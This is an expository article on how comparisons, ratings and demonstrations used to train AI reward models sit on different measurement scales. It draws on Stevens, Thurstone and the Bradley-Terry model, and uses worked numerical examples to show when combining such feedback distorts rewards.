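# Combining demonstrations, ratings and comparisons in one reward model: the problem of measurement scales

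## Reward models, three kinds of human feedback and the types of measurement scale

A reward model is a learned function that gives a number to a behaviour or an answer. Developers of AI systems use it to train a system towards outputs that score well, or to pick the best of several outputs. They need one because nobody has a formula for most of what people want. A reader can usually recognise a helpful answer but could hardly state a rule that scores every possible answer correctly, so developers collect human feedback on examples and fit a function to it. The method built around this step is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, where reinforcement learning means training a system by trial and error towards higher reward.

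People can give feedback by choosing the better of two answers, giving a single answer a mark out of five, or writing a good answer themselves. Because each kind of feedback is evidence of what people want, developers often train one reward model on several kinds at once. This can combine numbers from different scales without anyone noticing. The mistake is similar to averaging a Celsius reading and a Fahrenheit reading, which doesn't give a temperature on either scale. Measurement theory, a field that psychologists, mathematicians and philosophers share, has the terms for explaining when such numbers can be soundly combined.

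### Training and using a reward model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes a standard three-stage procedure for training language models. Developers first train a language model to imitate answers that people wrote. They then ask people to choose between two of the model's answers at a time, and train a reward model on the choices. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

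Engineers usually build a reward model from a trained language model by replacing the final layer, which predicts the next piece of text, with one that outputs a single number. The rest of the network turns the prompt and the answer into a long list of numbers (4,096 in the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA that Liu and colleagues list), and the new layer computes a weighted sum of them. Training adjusts the whole network to make the feedback people gave as probable as possible. This requires a response model, an assumed probability of each human response given the underlying reward. For choices between pairs, the usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers one answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards.

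With the reward model in place, the language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left to itself this process tends to go wrong, because the language model can drift into odd answers that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty, and the training maximises

average reward − τ × (divergence from the starting model),

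where the divergence measures how far the probabilities of the possible answers have moved, and τ is a number that sets the weight of the penalty. A simpler use involves no further training: the system drafts several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward.

An agent that acts over many steps needs a little more apparatus. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a household robot that arrives in a new home and has to learn where its owners keep things and which behaviours they dislike. At each step the robot observes the state of the room and chooses an action. It has no true reward function to consult, so it learns an estimate from the owners' feedback and then trains to collect as much estimated reward as it can over time. The total that counts is the return, the discounted sum of rewards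 along a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions):

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9 and three steps earn rewards of 1, 0 and 2, the return is 1 + 0 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.62. For a language model that answers a single prompt, the whole answer counts as one action, so its return equals its reward. The difference between reward and return matters when people give feedback on tasks with several steps. An owner who watches their robot clear a table judges the whole performance, and so responds to something like the return, while the reward model has to assign a number to each step.

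### Comparisons, ratings and demonstrations

A comparison is a judgment that one of two items is better. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to the answers of many language models, in which a person asked whether the model knew who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking the latest sources, and the person preferred this answer. The choice alone doesn't show whether the preferred answer was slightly better or vastly better. In a graded comparison, the person also says how much better it was, in ordered words such as "slightly" or "much". Comparisons are so dominant in current practice that, as Metz and colleagues remark, many people treat learning from human feedback and learning from comparisons as the same thing.

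A rating is a label from an ordered set, given to one item. Suppose the same person sees only GPT-4's answer and rates it 4 on a scale from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). We then know that the answer fell into the person's fourth category, but not where they put the cut-points, the levels of quality that separate one category from the next. Two people could have the same opinion of the answer but rate it differently because one is more reluctant to give high ratings.

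A demonstration is an example of desired behaviour that a person produces. An annotator might write the answer about the South African president from scratch, or the robot's owner might put the cups away while the robot watches. A demonstration includes no score and no rejected alternative. One can infer that the behaviour was good compared with other things the person might have done, but how good depends on the person's skill and care. Demonstrations also take a lot of effort, and Liu and colleagues point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

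Metz and colleagues treat every piece of feedback as a measurement, taken from a particular person through a particular interface. On a literal reading, a comparison button, a five-point form and a demonstration are measuring instruments, and developers hope they all measure the same quantity. For any instrument, one can ask which features of its numbers reflect what is being measured and which are only conventions.

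### Scale types and admissible transformations

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) is the classic treatment of that question. It grew out of a committee that the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed in 1932 to decide whether human sensation can be measured. The committee's physicists and psychologists still disagreed after seven years of debate, and Stevens concluded that they were disagreeing about the word "measurement". He argued that if measurement is any assignment of numerals to things by a rule, then different rules produce different kinds of scale. One can identify the kind by asking which changes to the numbers would leave the scale fit for its purpose.

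Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, call a transformation admissible if it preserves everything the measurement established. They add several types of scale, including the difference scale, to Stevens's four (nominal, ordinal, interval and ratio).

| Scale | What the measurement establishes | Admissible transformations | Everyday case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | which items are the same | any relabelling that keeps different items apart | numbers on football shirts |
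| Ordinal | order | any increasing function | finishing order in a race |
| Interval | ratios of differences | x → ax + b, with a > 0 | temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit |
| Difference | differences in a fixed unit | x → x + b | calendar years, whatever year the count starts from |
| Ratio | ratios, and so a zero | x → ax, with a > 0 | weight |

Finishing positions in a race are the same whether the winner was ahead by a stride or by ten minutes. They record only order, so replacing 1, 2, 3, 4 with 1, 2, 50, 51 would lose no information. Temperature scales also let us compare the sizes of differences. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies by 9/5 and adds 32, which changes both the unit and the zero, but a rise that was twice another rise is still twice as large. Weight has a natural zero, so only the unit is arbitrary.

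A difference scale has a fixed unit and an arbitrary zero, whereas a ratio scale has a fixed zero and an arbitrary unit. Neither is therefore a stronger version of the other.

Suppes and Zinnes stress that identifying the scale type requires knowing what the numbers represent and how, which the numbers alone don't show. This matters in practice for reward models because a reward model will output a score such as 1.73 for an answer whatever sort of feedback it was trained on, and the decimals are no evidence that distances between answers mean anything.

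Suppes and Zinnes call a numerical statement meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every admissible transformation of the numbers in it. Suppose the highest temperature was 100 degrees Fahrenheit yesterday and 110 today. The ratio of today's temperature to yesterday's is 1.10 in Fahrenheit, but 1.15 in Celsius, where the temperatures are 37.8 and 43.3 degrees. The statement "Today's temperature is 1.10 times yesterday's" is therefore meaningless, because it is true in Fahrenheit and false in Celsius. Statements about ratios of temperature differences are meaningful, because converting between the scales leaves those ratios unchanged. If three days reach 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit, the first rise is 0.95 times the second in both Fahrenheit and Celsius. A meaningful statement can still be false, such as the statement that the first of those three days was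 the hottest, which is false under every admissible transformation.

A race shows why averaging positions can mislead. Suppose runners from team A finish first and fourth, and runners from team B finish second and third. Both teams have an average position of 2.5. If the four times were 20, 21, 22 and 30 minutes, team B was faster, averaging 21.5 minutes to team A's 25. If they were 20, 28, 29 and 30, team A was faster, averaging 25 minutes to team B's 28.5. The finishing order is the same in both cases, so it can't determine which team had the better average time. But Mayo-Wilson notes in *Measured Inference* that if every runner on one team finishes ahead of every runner on the other, the positions alone are enough to determine which team had the better average time.

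### Objections to Stevens's scheme

Under the rules Stevens drew from the classification, medians are proper for ordinal data, while means require at least an interval scale. Williams (2021), in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses*, illustrates the reason with an example. Four people state how satisfied they are with life, using four ordered phrases, and the two who own pets report more satisfaction than the two who do not. If the phrases are coded as 1, 2, 3, 4, a standard test on the means finds no significant difference (p = 0.106). If they are coded as 0, 1, 1000, 1002, which preserves the order, the same test finds a highly significant difference (p < 0.001). A test that uses only ranks gives p = 0.33 with either coding.

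Many statisticians still reject the rules. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, argue that the scale type depends on the question and on background knowledge as much as on the data. They give the example of a reception where guests received raffle tickets numbered in order of arrival, and ticket 126 won. The number served as a label that identified the winner. The holder of ticket 56 used the order of the numbers to conclude that he had come too early to win. Another guest took 126 as a head count and remarked that the room did not look that full. They also cite the statistician John Tukey's point that an instrument with small calibration errors does not strictly give an interval scale, but keeping only the order of its readings would discard much of what it had measured.

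Other critics object to the classification itself. Larroulet Philippi, in *On Measurement Scales*, finds the distinction between ordinal and interval too coarse. Suppes and Zinnes describe a scale in between, which orders the items and the gaps between them but doesn't establish how many times larger one gap is than another. Williams adds that a researcher may not care whether a result would hold under some bizarre recoding. Even Stevens admitted that the averages he ruled out often lead to fruitful results.

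These are good reasons not to let a label such as "ordinal" dictate a method, but they are weaker objections to the transformation test when it is applied to reward models. Mayo-Wilson separates claims about the recorded numbers, for which statistics may need no theory of scales, from claims about the attribute behind the numbers, for which it needs further assumptions. Reward learning is about the attribute, since developers care much more about the reward that the marks are supposed to reflect than about the average mark. They also know in advance that they will use the numbers to decide which outputs the training should favour. And they can't dismiss a bizarre recoding as irrelevant, because anyone who trains on marks from 1 to 5 as they stand has already chosen one coding among many, and the sizes of the gaps between its values will affect the training.

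The scale type can also be derived mathematically from a response model. The admissible changes to the reward are those that leave the probability of every possible response the same, because no amount of such feedback could detect them. Under the Bradley-Terry model, for instance, Liu and colleagues observe that adding the same amount to all rewards does not alter any predicted choice. A different response model may admit different changes, so the scale type is only as secure as the model's assumptions. Velleman and Wilkinson themselves grant that checking, after an analysis, whether a scale type is plausible can help "ferret out nonsense".

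### Four answers to one prompt

Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, A, B, C and D, with true rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 5. Fixing the true rewards lets us check what a given kind of feedback recovers, though Metz and colleagues caution that a true reward may not exist where people judge by taste or contradict themselves. For each type of scale, the table gives one admissible rewriting of the four rewards and marks which true statements hold under every admissible rewriting.

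| Scale | One rewriting of 0, 1, 2, 5 | "D is better than C" | "The gap from C to D is three times the gap from B to C" | "D is better than C by 3" | "D is worth 2.5 times C" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | 0, 1, 10, 11 | yes | no | no | no |
| Interval | 3, 13, 23, 53 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Difference | 7, 8, 9, 12 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Ratio | 0, 2, 4, 10 | yes | yes | no | yes |

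The losses affect training. Suppose one language model always gives answer C and another gives B half the time and D half the time. By the true rewards the second model is better, averaging 3 against the first model's 2. The ordinal rewriting ranks the four answers in the same order, but it gives the second model an average of 6 against 10, so training on those numbers would push the system towards C.

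Merging adds a further difficulty because each set of numbers can be transformed separately. Suppes and Zinnes consider the claim that weight plus height comes to the same total for everyone in a group. Someone of 60 kilograms and 180 centimetres and someone of 70 kilograms and 170 centimetres both total 240. With weight in pounds, the totals are about 312 and 324, and the claim is false. If both quantities were on difference scales, where only the zero point can change, changing it would shift every total by the same amount and the claim would still be true. Whether two measurements can meaningfully be added therefore depends on which transformations each allows, and the same holds for two reward models of the same four answers. The remaining questions are which transformations comparisons, ratings and demonstrations each allow, and what happens to the statements about A, B, C and D when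 developers merge the results.

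## Comparisons: how choices between pairs yield distances

Suppose an annotator compares every pair of the four answers A, B, C and D, whose true rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 5, and never makes a mistake. The better answer wins every time, however often the annotator repeats the task. Rewards of 0, 1, 10 and 11 would lead to the same choices, as would any other four numbers in the same order. Error-free comparisons therefore put the answers on an ordinal scale, and collecting more of them doesn't reveal the distances between the rewards.

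Economists built a doctrine on this point in the first half of the twentieth century. *Choice-based cardinal utility* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2016) describes how Vilfredo Pareto and his followers reconstructed consumer demand theory from rankings alone. On their view, a person's utility (the economists' counterpart of reward) is purely ordinal, so it makes no sense to say that someone prefers hot chocolate to coffee more strongly than tea to herbal tea. The economist Allen wrote in 1935 that acts of choice cannot express such a claim, and that only introspection or questioning could support it.

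Real annotators are less consistent than this. They may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow, especially when the two are close in quality. Binary choices give information about distance only because of this inconsistency.

### Thurstone's Case V

The psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out how to use it in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). He wanted to measure qualities such as the excellence of handwriting, for which no physical scale exists. His starting point was that a judge who looks at the same specimen on several occasions doesn't always see the same degree of excellence in it. The impressions vary around a typical level, which Thurstone took as the specimen's value on the scale. In its general form the law is

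S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂).

S₁ and S₂ are the values of two specimens, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the spreads of the impressions they produce. The correlation r allows for influences that affect both impressions at once, such as a generous mood that makes both specimens look better. The judges' choices determine x₁₂, the point on a standard normal curve where the area to the left equals the proportion of judgments favouring the first specimen.

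If every pair could have its own correlation, there would always be more unknowns than observed proportions. Thurstone therefore set out five cases with different simplifying assumptions. The simplest, Case V, assumes that the impressions are uncorrelated and that every specimen has the same spread σ.

Case V is easy to derive. Let the perceived quality of item i be its true quality qᵢ plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The difference between two perceived qualities is then also normal, with mean qᵢ − qⱼ and variance σ² + σ² = 2σ². The judge chooses i whenever this difference is positive, so

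P(i over j) = Φ((qᵢ − qⱼ) / (σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Each probability corresponds to exactly one difference, which means that we can run the formula backwards:

qᵢ − qⱼ = σ√2 × Φ⁻¹(P(i over j)).

*A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, 2017) gives an example in which observers choose one image over another in 23 of 30 trials. The proportion is 0.767, and Φ⁻¹(0.767) is about 0.73. Multiplying by √2 puts the images 1.03σ apart.

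### The Bradley-Terry model and the four answers

The Bradley-Terry model, the usual response model for reward models, arrives at distances by way of odds. Give each item a positive strength v, and assume that the odds of choosing i over j equal vᵢ/vⱼ. An item with three times the strength of another then wins three times for every loss, and

P(i over j) = vᵢ / (vᵢ + vⱼ).

Now write each strength as v = exp(βr), where r is the reward and β is the inverse temperature, which says how reliably choices follow the reward. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by vᵢ gives

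P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(rᵢ − rⱼ))).

The odds are exp(β(rᵢ − rⱼ)), so taking logarithms recovers the difference in reward:

rᵢ − rⱼ = (1/β) ln(P / (1 − P)).

With β = 1, annotators who follow this model would choose among the four answers as follows.

| Pair | Probability of choosing the first | Odds | Logarithm of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 0.731 | 2.72 | 1 |
| C over B | 0.731 | 2.72 | 1 |
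| D over C | 0.953 | 20.1 | 3 |
| C over A | 0.881 | 7.39 | 2 |
| D over B | 0.982 | 54.6 | 4 |
| D over A | 0.993 | 148 | 5 |

Someone who knew only the probabilities could work out that the gaps between neighbouring answers are 1, 1 and 3. The rewards 0, 1, 10 and 11, which fitted the error-free choices perfectly, fit these probabilities badly, because they imply that annotators would choose C over B more than 99.9% of the time. We can also tell from the gaps which of the two earlier language models is better. The one that gives B or D with equal chances is better than the one that always gives C, because the gap from C to D is 3 and the gap from B to C is only 1.

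The first three rows determine the gaps between the rewards, and the other three can be used to test the model. Under the model the logarithms add, so the value for C over A must be 1 + 1 = 2. If annotators chose C over A only 75% of the time, no four rewards could reproduce all the probabilities, and the Bradley-Terry model would be wrong for these answers.

Counting wins loses some of this information. If annotators compare all six pairs equally often, A wins 13% of its comparisons, B 34%, C 55% and D 98%. The gaps between these percentages are 21, 21 and 42 points, so the last gap looks about twice as large as each of the others, when it is three times as large. The percentages understate this gap because D already wins nearly every comparison and can't win more than 100%. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk therefore class vote counts as ordinal.

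In *Psychometric scaling of TID2013 dataset*, Mikhailiuk, Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk compared vote counts with Case V scores on a large collection of distorted images. They picked 300 pairs on which the two methods disagreed most and had ten new observers judge them. The rank correlation between differences in score and the observers' choices was 0.52 for vote counts and 0.69 for Case V. Part of Case V's advantage probably came from better data, since its scores also used comparisons between images of different scenes, which the original vote counts lacked.

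### Noise as the unit of measurement

β and the rewards appear in the Bradley-Terry formula only as a product, so doubling β to 2 and halving the rewards to 0, 0.5, 1 and 2.5 leaves every probability in the table unchanged. No number of comparisons can therefore distinguish a careful annotator who sees small differences from a careless one who sees large differences. Developers usually set β to 1, which amounts to measuring reward in units of the annotators' noise.

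Thurstone embraced this idea in *A Mental Unit of Measurement*, proposing the spread of judgments about a standard item as the natural unit for mental measurement. Psychologists had been using the "just noticeable difference", which he considered arbitrary because it depends on how often a judge must notice a difference for it to count. He suggested defining it by a 75% chance of a correct judgment, and image research still uses a similar convention. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk choose the unit so that items one unit apart produce a 75% preference. Two units then correspond to 91%. In the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, a 75% preference corresponds to a gap of ln 3, or about 1.10, so this convention would change the gaps of 1, 1 and 3 to 0.91, 0.91 and 2.73.

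The scale type depends on how the unit is defined. If rewards are defined in units of noise, only the zero is arbitrary, and comparisons give a difference scale. If reward has its own unit and β is unknown, both the unit and the zero are arbitrary, and comparisons give an interval scale. Annotators normally compare answers to the same prompt, so in both cases the zero can be chosen separately for each prompt.

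This matters when some annotators are noisier than others. Suppose careful annotators with β = 2 compare A with B, while hurried annotators with β = 0.5 compare C with D. The careful group chooses B over A 88% of the time, and the hurried group chooses D over C 82% of the time. A developer who sets β to 1 for everyone gets a gap of 2 between A and B and a gap of 1.5 between C and D, although the true gaps are 1 and 3.

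The strengths v are on a different type of scale, a ratio scale. Psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived them from simple postulates about choice, and *Some Asymptotic Properties of Luce's Beta Learning Model* starts from his result that they form such a scale. For the four answers, the strengths are 1, 2.72, 7.39 and 148. Multiplying them all by 10 leaves the odds unchanged and adds 2.30 to every logarithm. When β = 1, these logarithms are the rewards, so being free to choose the unit of strength is the same as being free to choose the zero point of reward.

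Comparisons don't establish a zero for reward, even though strength is measured on a ratio scale. An answer with zero strength would never win, and its reward would be minus infinity. D has 20 times the strength of C, which means only that annotators choose D 20 times as often as C when they compare the two. The claim that D is worth 2.5 times as much as C is still meaningless.

### What survives if the noise curve is unknown

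Case V uses a normal curve to turn differences in quality into probabilities, while the Bradley-Terry model uses a logistic one. Mikhailiuk and colleagues note that the two give very similar results in practice. Yellott's *The Relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (1977) cites a proof that Case V turns into Luce's model, which for pairs is the Bradley-Terry model, if the errors follow a double exponential distribution, a skewed curve, instead of a normal one. Yellott showed that, for comparisons between pairs, other error distributions lead to the same model. So even someone who knew the choice probabilities exactly could not infer from them how a judge's impressions of a single item vary.

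The choice of curve affects distances somewhat. If a developer applies the normal curve to the probabilities 0.731, 0.731 and 0.953, the gaps are in the ratio 1 : 1 : 2.71. Comparing D with A could in principle reveal the error, because the sum of the three gaps under the normal curve implies that A should win about 2 comparisons in 1,000 against D, whereas it actually wins about 7. But detecting such a difference reliably takes thousands of comparisons of one very unequal pair.

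One can also avoid naming the curve. Ryan (2017) describes what economists call a Fechner representation, in which the probability of choosing one option over another never falls as the difference in utility grows. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, use a stricter version, in which a higher probability always means a larger difference:

P(a over b) ≥ P(c over d) if and only if u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d).

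Any choices that fit this description must satisfy the quadruple condition: if P(a over b) ≥ P(c over d), then P(a over c) ≥ P(b over d). This follows because u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d) can be rearranged as u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d). In the running example, annotators choose D over C more often than B over A (0.953 against 0.731), so they should also choose D over B more often than C over A, and they do (0.982 against 0.881).

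For four answers, the order of the probabilities determines the gaps less precisely than the Bradley-Terry model does. B beats A as often as C beats B, so those two gaps are equal. D beats C more often than C beats A, so the gap from C to D must be more than twice as large as either. It could be 2.1 times as large or 100 times, because both values put the six probabilities in the same order. The Bradley-Terry model gives a factor of exactly 3 because it assumes a logistic curve.

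More answers would narrow the range. If there were answers E and F such that E beat C, F beat E and D beat F, each 73.1% of the time, the distance from C to D would be three times the distance from A to B. The economist Gerard Debreu proved a general result of this kind, which Davidson and Marschak report. If the quadruple condition and some continuity hold, and the set of options is rich enough to include one for any intermediate probability, then a utility function exists and is unique up to a linear transformation, which makes it an interval scale. Baccelli and Mongin trace this line of work to Davidson and Marschak and to Block and Marschak's *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response* (1959).

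If a prompt has only a few answers, reward-model data fall far short of Debreu's conditions, and the ratios between gaps depend partly on the curve the developer assumed. A weaker consequence of the quadruple condition is easier to check because it involves only three items. If annotators choose a over b at least half the time and b over c at least half the time, they should choose a over c at least as often as they make either of those choices. Davidson and Marschak call this strong stochastic transitivity and show that, for exactly three options, it is also sufficient for a utility function to exist.

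### When some pairs are noisier than others

All of these models use one curve for every pair. Thurstone (1927), in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, showed what can go wrong when some pairs are noisier than others. He imagined three handwriting specimens, A, B and C, each harder to judge than the last, with the spread of opinion growing by a factor of 1.5 each time. B lies one of A's standard deviations above A, and C lies one of B's standard deviations above B. Judges would choose B over A 71% of the time, and C over B just as often. Case V, which assumes equal noise, would therefore make the two gaps equal, although the second is 1.5 times the first. Thurstone thought this assumption was safe for lifted weights, where the cylinders look alike and careful experimenters keep them at the same temperature, but doubtful for English compositions, which are closer to a language model's answers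 than the weights are.

Noise can also depend on which two items a person sees together. If two answers are identical except that one contains a wrong date, annotators who notice the date will choose the correct answer almost every time, even if the mistake matters little. But two essays in different styles may differ a lot in quality and still divide the annotators, because their merits are hard to weigh against each other. If β is 5 for the nearly identical answers and their true gap is 0.6, the correct one wins 95.3% of the time, the same rate as for D over C. A model with β fixed at 1 would estimate the gap as 3.

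He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, point out that the models of Debreu and Luce leave out how easily people can tell two options apart. Their own model allows this to vary from pair to pair, so a choice probability alone no longer determines a distance. It still shows which answer is better as long as the noise isn't biased toward either answer, because the better one should then win more than half the time.

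Equal choice probabilities don't imply equal differences in value when comparisons are so easy that people always choose the same option. Davidson and Marschak observe that people will always take six cents over five, and a large sum of money over nothing. If equal probabilities meant equal differences, the extra cent would be worth as much as the large sum. An old rule in psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli, therefore treats differences that people notice equally often as equal "unless noticed always or never".

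Unanimous choices are common in small samples. If all 30 judges choose the same item, the estimated probability is 1 and both formulas give an infinite distance. Thurstone sometimes dropped proportions above 0.97 or below 0.03 as unreliable. In simulations with known scores, Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk found that leaving out unanimous pairs makes the estimated distances too small, while keeping them in an ordinary maximum-likelihood fit makes the distances too large. To correct this, they add a weak prior that favors moderate distances.

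Nearly unanimous pairs also give imprecise distances. If the measured rate for D over A is 98.0% when it should be 99.3%, the estimated gap falls from 5 to 3.9. An error of the same size in the rate for B over A would reduce the gap between them only from 1 to 0.93. Close comparisons therefore measure distance better, and a developer can measure a large gap more accurately by adding up a chain of small ones.

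Developers can test for unequal noise if they have enough comparisons. With four items, comparing all six pairs gives just enough information to estimate a separate spread for each item using Thurstone's equations, so checking the result requires at least five items. *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* presents Thurstone's criterion for deciding between equal and unequal spreads. A good overall fit is weak evidence by itself. In the manual for his statistical software, the psychologist William Revelle applies Thurstone's method to 100 random orderings and gets a practically perfect score on a standard measure of fit.

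### Distances from pairs with a single label

Thurstone imagined a judge comparing the same pair hundreds of times. Reward-model developers typically get one label for each pair of answers, because a second opinion on an old pair costs as much as a first opinion on a new one. A single label gives a proportion of 0 or 1, which doesn't yield a usable distance. This problem affected 56% of the comparisons in the image collection that Mikhailiuk and colleagues studied, where the answers were unanimous, mostly because a single observer had judged the pair once.

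Reward models get around this by generalising across pairs. As Liu and colleagues explain, if the reward is a weighted sum of features, fitting the Bradley-Terry model is a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. Suppose annotators label 1,000 pairs of answers once each, and the only difference within each pair is that one answer cites a source. If the answer with the source wins 731 times, the fitted weight for citing a source is 1. Because the difference in features is the same in every pair, the 1,000 labels give the frequency that Thurstone would have obtained by repeating one comparison.

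Choices between pairs yield accurate distances if the pairs that the model treats as alike have similar gaps and similar noise. Suppose that citing a source improves an answer by 3 for half of the prompts, which ask for facts, and makes it worse by 1 for the other half, which ask for poems. The average improvement is 1. If the model's features don't distinguish the two kinds of prompt, the model can only fit the cited answer's overall win rate of 61%, the average of 95.3% and 26.9%. That rate corresponds to a gap of 0.45, less than half the true average. Mixing unlike pairs has pulled the overall rate towards 50%, and the model cannot distinguish this effect from ordinary noise.

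A large neural network can err in the opposite direction. If it is flexible enough to fit every label separately, it can always make the observed choices more probable by pushing the two rewards further apart. The Bradley-Terry likelihood sets no limit on these gaps, so their size depends on when training ends and on any penalty for large rewards. Two reward models trained on the same comparisons could then rank the answers identically but give different distances between them.

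### Agreement and strength of preference

Labels for a reward model usually come from many people, so the noise includes disagreement between people as well as each person's inconsistency. Thurstone extended the law to groups in his Case II, where each judge compares every pair once. He thought it safe to assume a normal distribution of opinion as long as the group "is not split in some curious way". When Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk apply Case V to groups, they use a single normal distribution for both sources of noise.

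The amount of disagreement between people is poor evidence of how strongly any of them feels. Suppose each annotator always chooses the answer they value more, and the gap in value between two answers averages 0.3 across annotators, with a standard deviation of 0.18. About 95% of them will prefer the first answer. If the average gap is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.8, the share is still about 95%, even though the preferences are ten times as strong. When a reward model pools its annotators, a large gap between two answers may therefore reflect wide agreement about something nobody cares much about, such as a missing comma.

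The ambiguity goes back to Thurstone's own work. In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, he asked 239 students at the University of Chicago which of two nationalities or ethnic groups they would rather associate with, for all 210 pairs of 21 groups. He fitted Case V and found that the predicted proportions differed from the observed ones by 0.03 on average, compared with about 0.02 when students answered the same question twice. He took a wide range of scale values as a sign of "rather strong and rather uniform" preferences. But strength and uniformity are different properties, and the data could not separate them because each student judged most pairs only once. The fit was worst for Jews, with an average error of 0.06. Thurstone attributed this to 15% of the students being Jewish and prejudice being common among the rest, which probably divided opinion in the way that the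 model rules out.

When annotators disagree, pooling their comparisons can reverse the order of the average rewards. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer X to answer Y by 1, and 40% prefer Y to X by 5. If preference strengths are comparable between people, Y's average reward is 1.4 higher than X's. But if each annotator always chooses their own favourite, X wins 60% of the comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry model assigns X a reward 0.41 higher than Y's.

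Giving each annotator a separate β, which Liu and colleagues review, helps when people agree on what is better and differ only in how reliably they choose it. It doesn't help with X and Y, where annotators want different things. Some developers fit a personal reward function for each annotator instead, but each person's unit of reward still depends on how noisy their choices are. Repeating some comparisons with the same annotators would show how much of the variation is inconsistency and how much is disagreement. Another option is to ask people how much better the preferred answer is, though the distances between the words used to grade the difference are also unknown.

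## Ratings and graded labels: ordered categories with unknown spacing

A mark out of five has the same weakness as the labels "slightly better" and "much better". The categories have a known order but unknown spacing. Ratings of single answers are the simpler case, and the usual statistical model for them also works for graded comparisons with one change.

### Cut-points and noise

Suppose a rater's impression of an answer equals the true reward r plus a random error. On a five-point form, four cut-points ψ₁ to ψ₄ separate the categories. The rater gives a 1 if the impression is below ψ₁, a 2 if it is between ψ₁ and ψ₂, and so on, up to a 5 if it is above ψ₄.

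Let F be the cumulative distribution of the error. The impression falls below cut-point ψₖ with probability F(ψₖ − r), so the chance of rating k is the chance of falling below the category's upper cut-point minus the chance of falling below its lower one:

P(k) = F(ψₖ − r) − F(ψₖ₋₁ − r),

where ψ₀ is minus infinity and ψ₅ is plus infinity. Statisticians call this an ordered logit if F is the logistic curve and an ordered probit if F is the normal curve.

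The four answers A, B, C and D have true rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 5. If the cut-points between ratings are 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 6, a rater who makes no errors rates the answers 1, 2, 3 and 4 respectively. With logistic errors and β = 1, the same answer can receive different ratings.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62.2% | 19.5% | 13.5% | 4.5% | 0.2% | 1.61 |
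| B | 37.8% | 24.5% | 25.8% | 11.3% | 0.7% | 2.13 |
| C | 18.2% | 19.5% | 35.4% | 25.1% | 1.8% | 2.73 |
| D | 1.1% | 1.8% | 9.0% | 61.2% | 26.9% | 4.11 |

Someone with only these percentages could recover the distances. The log-odds of a rating of 1 are 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, so the two rewards are 1 apart. The log-odds of a rating of 2 or below are 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B, again a difference of 1. Every cut-point should give the same difference, and if they disagree, the model is wrong for this pair. A's log-odds also give the positions of the cut-points, which are 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 6 above A's reward.

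As with comparisons, we infer the distances between rewards from the noise in the ratings. Adding 10 to every reward and every cut-point doesn't change any rating's probability, so ratings give a difference scale if the noise is the unit, and an interval scale if β is unknown. An advantage of ratings is that all prompts share one zero if raters keep the same cut-points from prompt to prompt, whereas comparisons within prompts leave each prompt with its own zero.

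The key assumption is that the cut-points stay fixed while the reward shifts. In *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022) point out that a model with separate cut-points for each condition can reproduce any pattern of ratings, and they call such a model "vacuous".

### Averaging the labels

Many developers skip the cut-points and train the reward model to predict the numerical rating directly. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) trains such a model on helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4, minimising the squared error between prediction and rating. The average minimises squared error, so with enough data each answer's reward becomes its average rating. Using that average as a reward assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is worth as much as the step from 3 to 4.

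Training on ratings can favour the worse model even when the ratings contain no errors. Suppose one language model always gives answer C, while another gives A half the time and D half the time. The ratings average 3 for the first model and 2.5 for the second, so training would favour C. But the second model has the higher average true reward, 2.5 against 2. The ratings hide this because the fourth category on the form is wide, covering true rewards from 3 to 6, so D's large lead over C shrinks to one point.

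Noise in the ratings partly corrects this error, because an answer's distance from each cut-point affects how often its ratings land on the other side. With the percentages in the table, the gamble on A or D averages 2.86 and beats C's 2.73. But if the raters become twice as reliable (β = 2), A, C and D average 1.32, 2.80 and 4.10. The gamble then loses again, by 2.71 to 2.80, so more reliable raters would lead this developer to the wrong choice.

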